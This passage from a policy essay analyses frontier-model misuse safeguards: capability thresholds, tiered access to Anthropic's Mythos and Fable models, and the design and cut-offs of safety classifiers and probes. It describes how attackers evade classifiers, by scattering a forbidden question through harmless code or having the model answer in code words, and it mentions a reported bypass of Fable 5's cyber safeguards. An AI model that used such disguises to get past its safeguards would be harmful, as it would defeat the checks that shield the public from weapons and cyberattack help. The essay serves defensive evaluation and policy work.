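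Safeguards also overlap, which the table doesn't account for. Once the classifier has removed 80% of the harm, 200 units are left. The restriction could prevent at most 160 of them, which is less than its downside of 200, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the model were certainly over the threshold. It makes more sense when the possible harm is larger. With a harm of 10,000 units, the classifier leaves 2,000, and the restriction is worthwhile once p is above 12.5%. On these numbers, broad restrictions make sense for novel weapons and the most serious cyberattacks, which is where Anthropic and OpenAI have used them.

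The calculation's largest omission is that nobody knows p. One company might use "cannot rule out" to mean 3% and another to mean 30%, which can lead to different decisions. The size of the harm is at least as uncertain, and for a rare catastrophe it can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The calculation also assumes that danger begins at the threshold, although a model just below it is nearly as dangerous as one just above.

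The table also adds up gains and losses that go to different people. When a developer restricts a model, it loses customers and researchers lose a tool, but the public bears most of the harm if something goes wrong. A company that counted only its own losses would act later than the table recommends. Finally, an overcautious safeguard is easier to correct than an inadequate one, because a developer can loosen a classifier later but can't take back instructions that a user has already saved.

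### The objections to acting without proof

One objection is that a developer can apply safeguards as a precaution and never decide whether its model has the dangerous capability. Anthropic described its decision on Opus 4 as provisional, yet 13 months later it was still only "treating" its models as having reached CB-1. A company that never says its model is dangerous avoids bad publicity and gives outsiders no definite claim to check. Outsiders also struggle to check the safeguards. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI's standard for High security is so vague that a claim to have met it "is basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

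The reply is that a finding would not improve protection if the company already applies the full safeguards, and that in biology a finding might never be possible. This is convincing as long as the company really does apply them all. It doesn't help with Mythos 5 and CB-2, where Anthropic determined that the model was below the threshold. A company could answer much of the objection by publishing a rough estimate of p with its decision. Even without a finding, it would then have made a claim that later evidence could show to be wrong.

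The other objection is that precaution blocks useful work without proof that the work is dangerous. Safeguards do block some useful work. OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to security. In biology, SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests of whether models answer harmless questions and refuse hazardous ones. One Anthropic model scored only about 37% for answering the harmless questions until early November 2026, when its score rose to 57%. Either poor tuning or deliberate caution could explain the low score, but researchers go without answers in both cases. The improvement suggests that some of the blocking was unnecessary.

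Defenders of precaution reply that proof could come too late. An OpenAI researcher wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that he couldn't say for sure whether ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating the agent High without definitive evidence.

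In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This makes attempted misuse by users more plausible, though it doesn't establish how much the model would have helped the scientists.

How well these replies work depends on the safeguard. They justify a narrow classifier that few legitimate users notice, because even a small chance of preventing a mass-casualty attack is worth that inconvenience. A restriction on a whole field of research needs stronger evidence. A developer that imposes one because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability should at least state what result would lead it to lift the restriction. Anthropic did this in general terms for Opus 4, when it said it might return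 the model to its older protections if it determined that the model was below the threshold.

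## How do the results set what is blocked, and for whom?

A developer that decides a model needs safeguards must then choose which requests to block and whether to block them for everyone. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same model weights under two sets of safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

Their predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026. Anthropic decided against a general release because the model's abilities had increased so much, and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models. It grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by early June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

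On 9 June, Anthropic judged its new classifiers robust enough to let the public use a model of this class. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic blocks distillation partly because somebody could release the resulting model without safeguards.

Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber safeguards. Each exemption covers one field because a vaccine researcher, for example, has no need to write exploits.

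### From weapons questions to most of biology

When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wanted its biology classifiers to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, as quoted in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Fable 5, by contrast, launched with a block on most biology and chemistry requests.

Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried about well-resourced attackers who wanted help with high-risk research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. Its example was the gene-therapy test in which Mythos 5 predicted whether modified virus shells would assemble. That skill could help someone develop a treatment or design a dangerous virus.

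A narrow classifier is a poor defence against this kind of misuse because it detects questions about known weapons, and a team working on a new weapon would mostly ask the same questions as a gene-therapy company. To keep the model from helping such a team, Anthropic had to block the whole type of work.

The virus-shell score can't fully explain the timing, though, because earlier models had passed the same mark and the company had kept its biology block narrow for them. Mythos 5 differed from them in its steady accuracy on misleading data and in how several expert red-teamers judged it.

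Outsiders can't easily check experts' impressions. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, objects that the company disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had given outside reviewers a nearly final version of the model to assess some other risks.

The test results justified blocking advanced research, but Fable 5 also blocked many questions about ordinary medicine because Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate harmless biology from dangerous biology. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, so it blocked almost all of biology and released the model for everything else. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

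### From exploits to whole attacks

In cybersecurity, Anthropic widened the block because the model could do more than write exploits. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. The tests on simulated networks had shown that the model could also map a target, find a way in, and move from one machine to others on the same network.

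If Anthropic had blocked only exploit writing, an attacker could have bought an exploit elsewhere and used Fable 5 for the other steps. Anthropic therefore designed the classifiers to cover offensive tasks in general. In its own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks with the classifiers on and the fallback off. Nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers, so the result shows that they cover the right requests but not that they resist an attack.

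According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's classifiers at launch blocked clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits. They also blocked ambiguous ones, such as a request to search software for flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. To reduce the chance of missing a harmful request, Anthropic also blocked some that were probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

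### Why a blocked request goes to a weaker model

When Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model, the system tells the user. At launch the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, which was already available to everyone, so an attacker whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 gains nothing from the release of Fable 5. A harmless user whose request falls back still gets an answer.

The test results show how much ability the fallback removes. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced full exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8, so the fallback removes most of that ability. On CyberGym's known flaws, the two models scored nearly the same, so the fallback removes little, but Fable 5 wouldn't add much to what an attacker could already do.

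The right fallback model can differ by field. In August 2026, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic says is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. Blocked cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5.1 appeared in September. This is probably because a stronger fallback helps all users more, including attackers, so Anthropic can upgrade it only in fields where the new fallback would still be sufficiently less capable than Fable.

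Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, shows that this gap did not last. It includes scores for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. On CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. In designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. A model from the cheaper line had outscored one that Anthropic reserved for vetted users on both tests. Anthropic therefore can't use its latest Opus model as the fallback unless that model has strong safeguards of its own.

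### A safeguard that users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards limited help with developing frontier AI models, and at first Anthropic did not tell users when it applied. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that the AI policy analyst Dean Ball protested, and that Anthropic decided to notify users.

Anthropic was right to reverse its decision to hide the limit. When a limit is hidden, someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or Anthropic held it back, and independent testers may underestimate what the model can do. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this case, because many of the people who develop frontier models work for its competitors. An attacker who sees every block can work out where the boundary lies, but that is just as true in biology and cybersecurity, where Anthropic does tell users.

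### What users ran into

Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said at the launch that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The overblocking became a running joke. One observer wrote that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

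Anthropic reports that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this average doesn't show how often they intervened for the people most affected. Suppose that 4% of users are biologists or security specialists, that all users have the same number of sessions, and that every session of these specialists triggers a fallback. The overall rate would then be 4%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure, even though the model would be nearly useless to two professions and nobody else would notice a problem.

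The two products are the same model, so the difference between their scores is another measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The safeguards probably account for most of that gap, because Opus 4.8 completed the tasks on which the cyber classifiers intervened. On a test of scientific computing in November, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 was only 0.7 points. The two tests are too different to show whether the safeguards' effect on performance had shrunk.

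### How the boundary moved

Anthropic changed what Fable blocks three times in the first three months.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What the classifiers still diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Most of biology and chemistry; offensive security work; searches for software flaws |
| 1 July | Stricter cyber classifier | The same, plus more harmless coding and debugging |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design and other professional research |
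| September (Fable 5.1) | Searches for software flaws allowed; about 60% fewer cyber interventions | Exploit writing, penetration testing, searches for flaws in compiled programs; research and development in the life sciences |

The July change followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic restored it with a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work. But Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so most of what the stricter classifier blocked was available to attackers elsewhere.

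For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content. The new version described harmless uses in much more detail. Anthropic also asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could then answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work.

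It still could not do professional research. A classifier that sees only the request often can't tell such research from preparation for an attack. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and with the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

The 85% reduction therefore helped some users far more than others. About 15 of every 100 biology requests that the system used to divert still went to Opus. A student or a patient might never see another fallback, while a virologist might notice no difference. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

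The September change went further, because Anthropic changed the rule as well as the classifier's accuracy. Searching for flaws had been blocked since June, and Anthropic allowed it in Fable 5.1. Users still could not have the model write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) or look for flaws in compiled programs. Blocking that last use makes sense because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

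This new line fits the measurements fairly well. Weaker models could already find many flaws but were far behind at turning them into working exploits. But the measurements can't be the only reason for the change, because Mythos 5.1 was the strongest cyber model Anthropic had released, and Anthropic still loosened the cyber block for its public version. The company must also have considered the benefit for defenders and its greater confidence in the classifier.

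The 60% figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic describes it both as a fall in false positives and as a fall in interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. The figure does not separate interventions that disappeared because the classifier made fewer mistakes from those that disappeared because Anthropic now permits the work.

### Access for vetted cyber defenders

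A classifier can't identify who is asking, so the remaining option for dual-use work is to check the user. Anthropic has done this since it introduced ASL-3 in May 2025. It reported then that it exempted some users from the classifiers after staff had examined whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well they protected information.

By December 2026 Anthropic had turned this into a formal scheme for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which cover the Mythos models and recent Opus and Sonnet models.

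| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | What the tier allows | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Also evidence of professional standing, background checks on staff, company-controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | 75 |
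| Specialized Access | Organisations | Also authority to test critical systems; an in-depth review with the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

Anthropic applies stricter checks to more dangerous abilities. Confirming a flaw mainly helps the people who have to fix it, so an applicant may need only a passport and an explanation. Mythos is furthest ahead of other models in exploit development, so for that Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant does this work for a living and that someone with authority over the target has approved each test.

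Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage for all users, whatever their tier, and it may withdraw access if it sees violations. By default, it keeps records of Mythos users' exchanges for 30 days. Its security requirements, such as replacing access keys every seven days, guard against attackers stealing the accounts of people who have passed the checks.

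Some customers can get the results of Mythos without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly. The company's product Claude Security runs Mythos in the background, scans a customer's code, and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it for an exploit, so Anthropic can offer the product to organisations it hasn't vetted for direct access to Mythos. A list of flaws could still help an attacker who had stolen the code, but much less than a finished exploit would.

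### Access for biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development, and leaves the other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI has a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted version of its services. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for researchers with beneficial aims.

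Vetting is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show a contract that names the system to be tested, and the client can confirm it. A biologist can show a legitimate employer and a good biosafety record, but neither establishes what the work is for. The well-funded team in Anthropic's CB-2 threat model would look much like a small biotechnology company. Checks on institutions are therefore better at keeping out lone amateurs than at keeping out well-funded teams, the threat that led Anthropic to widen its biology block.

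### OpenAI's tiers for cyber work

OpenAI also treats vetted users differently from ordinary ones, but it relies more on changing the model. Axios reports that it released a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so that approved defenders could look for flaws, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber followed for vetted customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber is trained differently from the model ordinary users get, whereas Anthropic gives vetted customers the same model with different classifiers.

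Anthropic's method makes it easier to see what users lose because of a safeguard, since any difference between Fable and Mythos comes from the safeguards. OpenAI's method can give specialists a better tool, but it also creates a second set of weights that is more dangerous than the public one and that the company has to protect from theft.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI divided users into more groups. Ordinary customers could use the model but not its most dangerous abilities, which gave them less access than the small group of testers but more than the accounts subject to stricter refusals. According to Axios, OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

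### Do these programmes favour large institutions?

Axios calls the AI companies "kingmakers" because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A well-connected bank can lobby more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software, even software the bank depends on. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry.

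This objection was largely right in the spring of 2026, when Project Glasswing was the only way to use Mythos. It has since weakened for defensive work. An independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, and a small firm can use Claude Security without hiring a team of specialists.

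Large organisations still have an advantage in offensive research. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, although independent researchers found some of the best-known flaws in widely used software. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation has to show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. These requirements are reasonable, but a company that already holds the right certificates can provide its evidence in an afternoon. The target for reviewing Red Team applications is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews take longer.

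Part of this advantage is hard to avoid. Large organisations leave more records that Anthropic can verify, and they can afford managed devices and background checks. But limits of 75 and 25 users constrain a multinational far more than a firm with five testers. A developer could let individuals develop exploits under supervision, for example on isolated systems that it runs. This would cost money but carry less risk than unrestricted access.

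Access also depends on an organisation's nationality and the customers it serves, as well as its size. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's October guidance for the Cyber Verification Program, the company also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest tier without a new review for current models, so organisations invited early still have an advantage over those that apply later.

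In biology, Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built its own laboratory and intends to run drug programmes. A biotechnology company that applies for Mythos may therefore be asking a future competitor for permission. Anthropic says it wants to work on diseases that the industry neglects, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. The US government's role in the programme brings in an outside party, but foreign applicants have little reason to regard it as neutral. Letting an independent reviewer hear appeals from rejected applicants would answer the objection better than adding places.

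## How does a classifier work, and how strict should it be?

Most people never apply for trusted access, so whether they get an answer to a biology or security question depends on a classifier. The classifier scores each request or reply for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a cut-off. Developers can train the classifier to separate harmful from harmless content better, which can reduce both missed misuse and blocked harmless requests. They can also lower the cut-off to catch more misuse, but this blocks more harmless requests, and raising it has the opposite effects.

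### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the method that Anthropic still builds on. It starts with a constitution, a set of written rules for what is forbidden and what is permitted. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. The permitted side includes listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. Without the permitted side, the classifier would have little basis for judging where dangerous chemistry ends, and it would block far too much.

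A helpful-only model then writes requests that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples or wraps them in known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. It also adds harmless text from contractors, not from customers' conversations. Finally, it trains a language model on the labelled examples until the model can score new ones.

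Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can change what a classifier blocks by rewriting the rules and generating new data, as it did for Fable 5's biology block in August 2026. It can also respond quickly to a new jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model wrote variations on attacks that red-teamers had already used, and the company retrained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two.

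However, the retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it could fix this by adding more examples of advanced but harmless biology.

### What the classifier gets to read

The input classifier gives the request a single score. The output classifier has to judge an unfinished reply, so after each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as one estimate passes the cut-off, but it can't take back words the user has already seen. The safeguard also depends on the surrounding software. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

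*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that work because each classifier checks either the request or the reply, but not both. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through long, harmless-looking code and ask the model to reassemble the question. The attacker can also have the model reply in code words, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. The reply then looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't read the request.

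These tricks make the model less capable, because it has to follow the disguise while it works on the problem. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. Under two attacks of this type, its score fell to 49% and 32.3%. The gap between those scores is a bad sign for defenders, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

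An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training. It was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so screening took about 50% more compute. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with separate input and output classifiers. They found only two in the new system, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

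### A cheap check first, a stronger one second

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of it is wasteful. In a two-stage design, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first stage can be very sensitive without annoying users.

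Cunningham and colleagues first used a small language model that needed about a third as much compute as the stronger classifier, and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the stronger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average exchange uses 0.33 units in the first stage and 0.10 in the second. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, so any further large saving had to come from there.

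They therefore replaced the small model with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, which represent what it is processing. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs very little extra computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model takes about 8 billion.

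Training a probe to work during a reply is harder, because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two conversations might open with the same question about fermentation, and only one might go on to ask for weapons advice. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, although it is harmless in both.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger the probe. They then weight each position in the training calculation by exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ is a constant they set to 1. A position with a score of 4 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −2. This gives little weight to the harmless opening and a lot to a high-scoring false alarm in a harmless conversation.

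On about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. The probe caught nearly as many attacks as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two worked better together than either alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes.

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange. When its score is high enough, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines them:

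final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

OpenAI divided the work differently in the monitor it built for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast first classifier checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model sorts it into categories such as weaponisation, high-risk dual-use help and low-risk general explanation, and the category determines whether the user may see it. The monitor covers users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final replies. By March 2026, OpenAI had applied the same design to cybersecurity for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

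OpenAI's first stage checks only whether the content is about biology, which is easier than recognising danger. The drawback is that it sends everything about biology, including a pupil's homework question, to the expensive reasoning model. Anthropic's probe checks for harm from the start, so it can let most homework questions through.

### How the published systems compare

| System | Catch rate | False positives | Computing cost |
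|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | Over 95% of new jailbreak attempts refused, against 14% without classifiers | Refusals in normal traffic up by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% on top of running the model |
| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | No single figure; about 1.4% of stored attacks beat the probe alone | 0.05% of normal traffic refused | 3.5% of the cost of the previous design |
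| OpenAI, July 2025 | First stage: 96.0% of biology content. Second stage: 83.8% of hazardous content in a hard test | No rate; 26.3% of first-stage flags and 35.3% of second-stage flags were wrong | None given with the error rates |

Nobody can rank these systems from the table, because a catch rate depends on the test and means little without a description of it. In Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the classifiers tested before launch blocked 99.7% of disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions, but only 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of another public question set. Anthropic was not aiming to block 100% of the public sets, because their makers had left out the most dangerous questions.

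Most of the fall in false positives from 0.38% to 0.05% probably came from better training or a different cut-off, not from exchange classifiers and probes. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, it refused only 0.073% of normal traffic. They measured the 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without blocking anything.

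The saving in computation is much clearer. If the older design added roughly 24% to the computation needed to run a model, as the 2025 system did, 3.5% of that would be less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the two papers used different classifiers to guard different models. But at around 1%, the extra computation is no longer much of a reason to leave a classifier off.

OpenAI's second-stage figures come from a deliberately difficult test, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and borderline cases of dual-use research. OpenAI reports the share of flags that were correct, but not the share of harmless examples that the monitor wrongly blocked, which can't be calculated without knowing how much of the test was hazardous. The monitor wrongly blocked about 46% of the harmless examples if half of the test was hazardous, but only about 5% if a tenth was.

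### Ten malicious sessions in ten million

Misuse makes up a far smaller share of real traffic than of any test set. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a day, 10 of them malicious, and its classifier blocks 99% of malicious sessions and 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day it blocks 9.9 malicious sessions and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked session in 5,000 is malicious.

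A better classifier with the same catch rate and a false-positive rate of 0.05% would block about 5,000 harmless sessions, a tenth as many. Still, only about one in 500 blocked sessions would be malicious.

A developer therefore can't treat a flag as proof of bad intent. Spending five minutes on each of 50,000 flags a day would take staff more than 4,000 hours. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a more practical arrangement, in which a blocked response goes to automated review first and to people only when necessary.

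A classifier's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. If each session contains 20 requests and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests at random, almost 1% of sessions, or nearly 100,000 a day, will contain a wrongly blocked request. In practice, the errors are concentrated among specialists, so they affect fewer sessions.

Suppose the service uses two stages. The first is a probe that uses 0.01 units of compute per session and sends 99.5% of malicious sessions and 5% of harmless ones to the second stage. The second is a strong classifier that uses 1 unit per session and blocks 99.5% of the malicious sessions it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

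The system catches 99.5% × 99.5%, or about 99%, of malicious sessions. The probe sends about 500,000 harmless sessions to the strong classifier, which blocks 5,000 of them. The probe uses 100,000 units a day and the strong classifier 500,000, a total of 600,000. Running the strong classifier on every session would use 10 million, so the two-stage system uses 6% as much. If the first stage used a third of a unit per session, like Cunningham and colleagues' small model, the total would be about 3.8 million units, or 38%.

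These invented rates are close to those of the real system, where the probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%.

The second stage can't catch a malicious session that the first stage has let through, so developers set the first cut-off to miss as little as possible. OpenAI required its topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content. Cunningham and colleagues set the first cut-off in their earlier two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. They set the second cut-off to limit false positives, so that the strong classifier, used alone, would flag no more than 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

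### How capability should move the cut-off

The right cut-off depends on how much harm a missed malicious session does compared with a wrongly blocked one. Suppose the service can run the classifier at that strict setting, with its 0.5% false-positive rate, or at either of two looser settings. Each wrongly blocked session counts as 1 unit of loss. The last three columns show the total daily loss for three levels of harm per missed malicious session.

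| Cut-off | Malicious sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked | Loss if a miss costs 1,000 | Loss if a miss costs 10,000 | Loss if a miss costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 21,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 505,000 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 50,000 | 50,100 | 51,000 | 150,000 |

The loose setting is best when a missed malicious session does 1,000 units of harm, the medium one when it does 10,000, and the strict one when it does a million. Going from loose to medium blocks about 2,700 more harmless sessions for each additional malicious session caught, and going from medium to strict blocks about 112,500 more for each.

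Capability evaluations help place a model in one of the last three columns. A loose cut-off is enough for a model that adds little to what an internet search provides, because a missed session does little additional harm. If the model can do the work of a scarce specialist, a missed session could be disastrous, so blocking tens of thousands of harmless sessions may be worthwhile.

Anthropic justified its broad biology block on Fable 5 by citing capability assessments, which indicated that the model could give a malicious actor significant help not available anywhere else. The fallback to an Opus model also makes a stricter setting easier to justify, because users lose less when a request is wrongly blocked.

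The calculation can show whether to tighten or loosen the cut-off, but not exactly where to set it, because nobody knows how much harm a miss would cause. Anthropic's ASL-3 report says that real-world statistics can't support a numerical estimate of the risk of AI-assisted weapons, and it sets no numerical target for how robust the safeguards must be. An evaluation can show that a new model is more dangerous than the last one, and so that the cut-off should not be looser than before, other things being equal, but it can't show whether the right false-positive rate is 0.05% or 0.5%.

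The cut-off doesn't have to be the same for everyone. If other signals narrowed the search to a group of 1,000 sessions that included all 10 malicious ones, applying the strict setting only to that group would still catch 9.9 of them, but it would block only about 5 harmless sessions instead of 50,000 across the service. OpenAI similarly applies stricter refusals to risky accounts, and its monitors also look at more context for those accounts, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This works only if OpenAI picks the right accounts, and an attacker can try to avoid the stricter treatment by opening a new one.

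A stricter cut-off is also a poor way to catch harmful requests that the classifier fails to recognize. If a jailbreak makes a question about a toxin look like one about cooking, the classifier gives it a low score, and a cut-off low enough to catch it would block many real questions about cooking. To fix this, the developer has to retrain the classifier or let it read more of the exchange.

A classifier's blind spots matter more than its average catch rate suggests. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. If a classifier missed one request in 20 at random, someone who needed 24 answers would have practically no chance of getting them all on the first try. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak can get past the classifier repeatedly, so the misses are not random.

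### What developers publish about their cut-offs

Developers publish some of the reasoning behind their cut-offs and a few of the numbers. OpenAI gives the 95% minimum for its topic classifier and says it prioritizes catching dangerous content, even though the monitor will sometimes block safe uses. That minimum applies to the first stage, where a mistake has minor consequences. For the reasoning model, which does the blocking, OpenAI gives error rates but not the rule it used to choose between them.

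Cunningham and colleagues give the 0.1% limit on WildChat and the weights in the final score, but not the probe score at which an exchange goes to the second stage. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic doesn't give the target false-positive rate for the classifiers it planned to deploy, but says the target is lower than for the earlier classifiers that red-teamers had attacked in a public challenge. The production classifiers are also smaller, and Anthropic acknowledges that both differences could make the deployed system easier to break. Its August 2026 explanation of Fable 5's biology block gives no cut-off or error rate.

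None of these documents connects a cut-off to an estimate of residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured methods for making such estimates.

The raw cut-off would be of little use to outsiders, because a score of 0.7 from one classifier doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another. Developers could more usefully publish the catch rate and the false-positive rate at their chosen setting. They could report these rates separately for each field, since a classifier can refuse well under 1% of all requests and still block a fifth of advanced biology questions. Publishing the rates would help attackers little, because they can already find out what a classifier blocks by testing it.

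## What does additional refusal training achieve, and when is it not enough?

Refusal training changes how the model itself replies, so it still works where no classifier is checking requests and replies from outside. It can also teach the model to answer the safe part of a question, while a classifier usually blocks the whole reply.

### How a model learns to refuse

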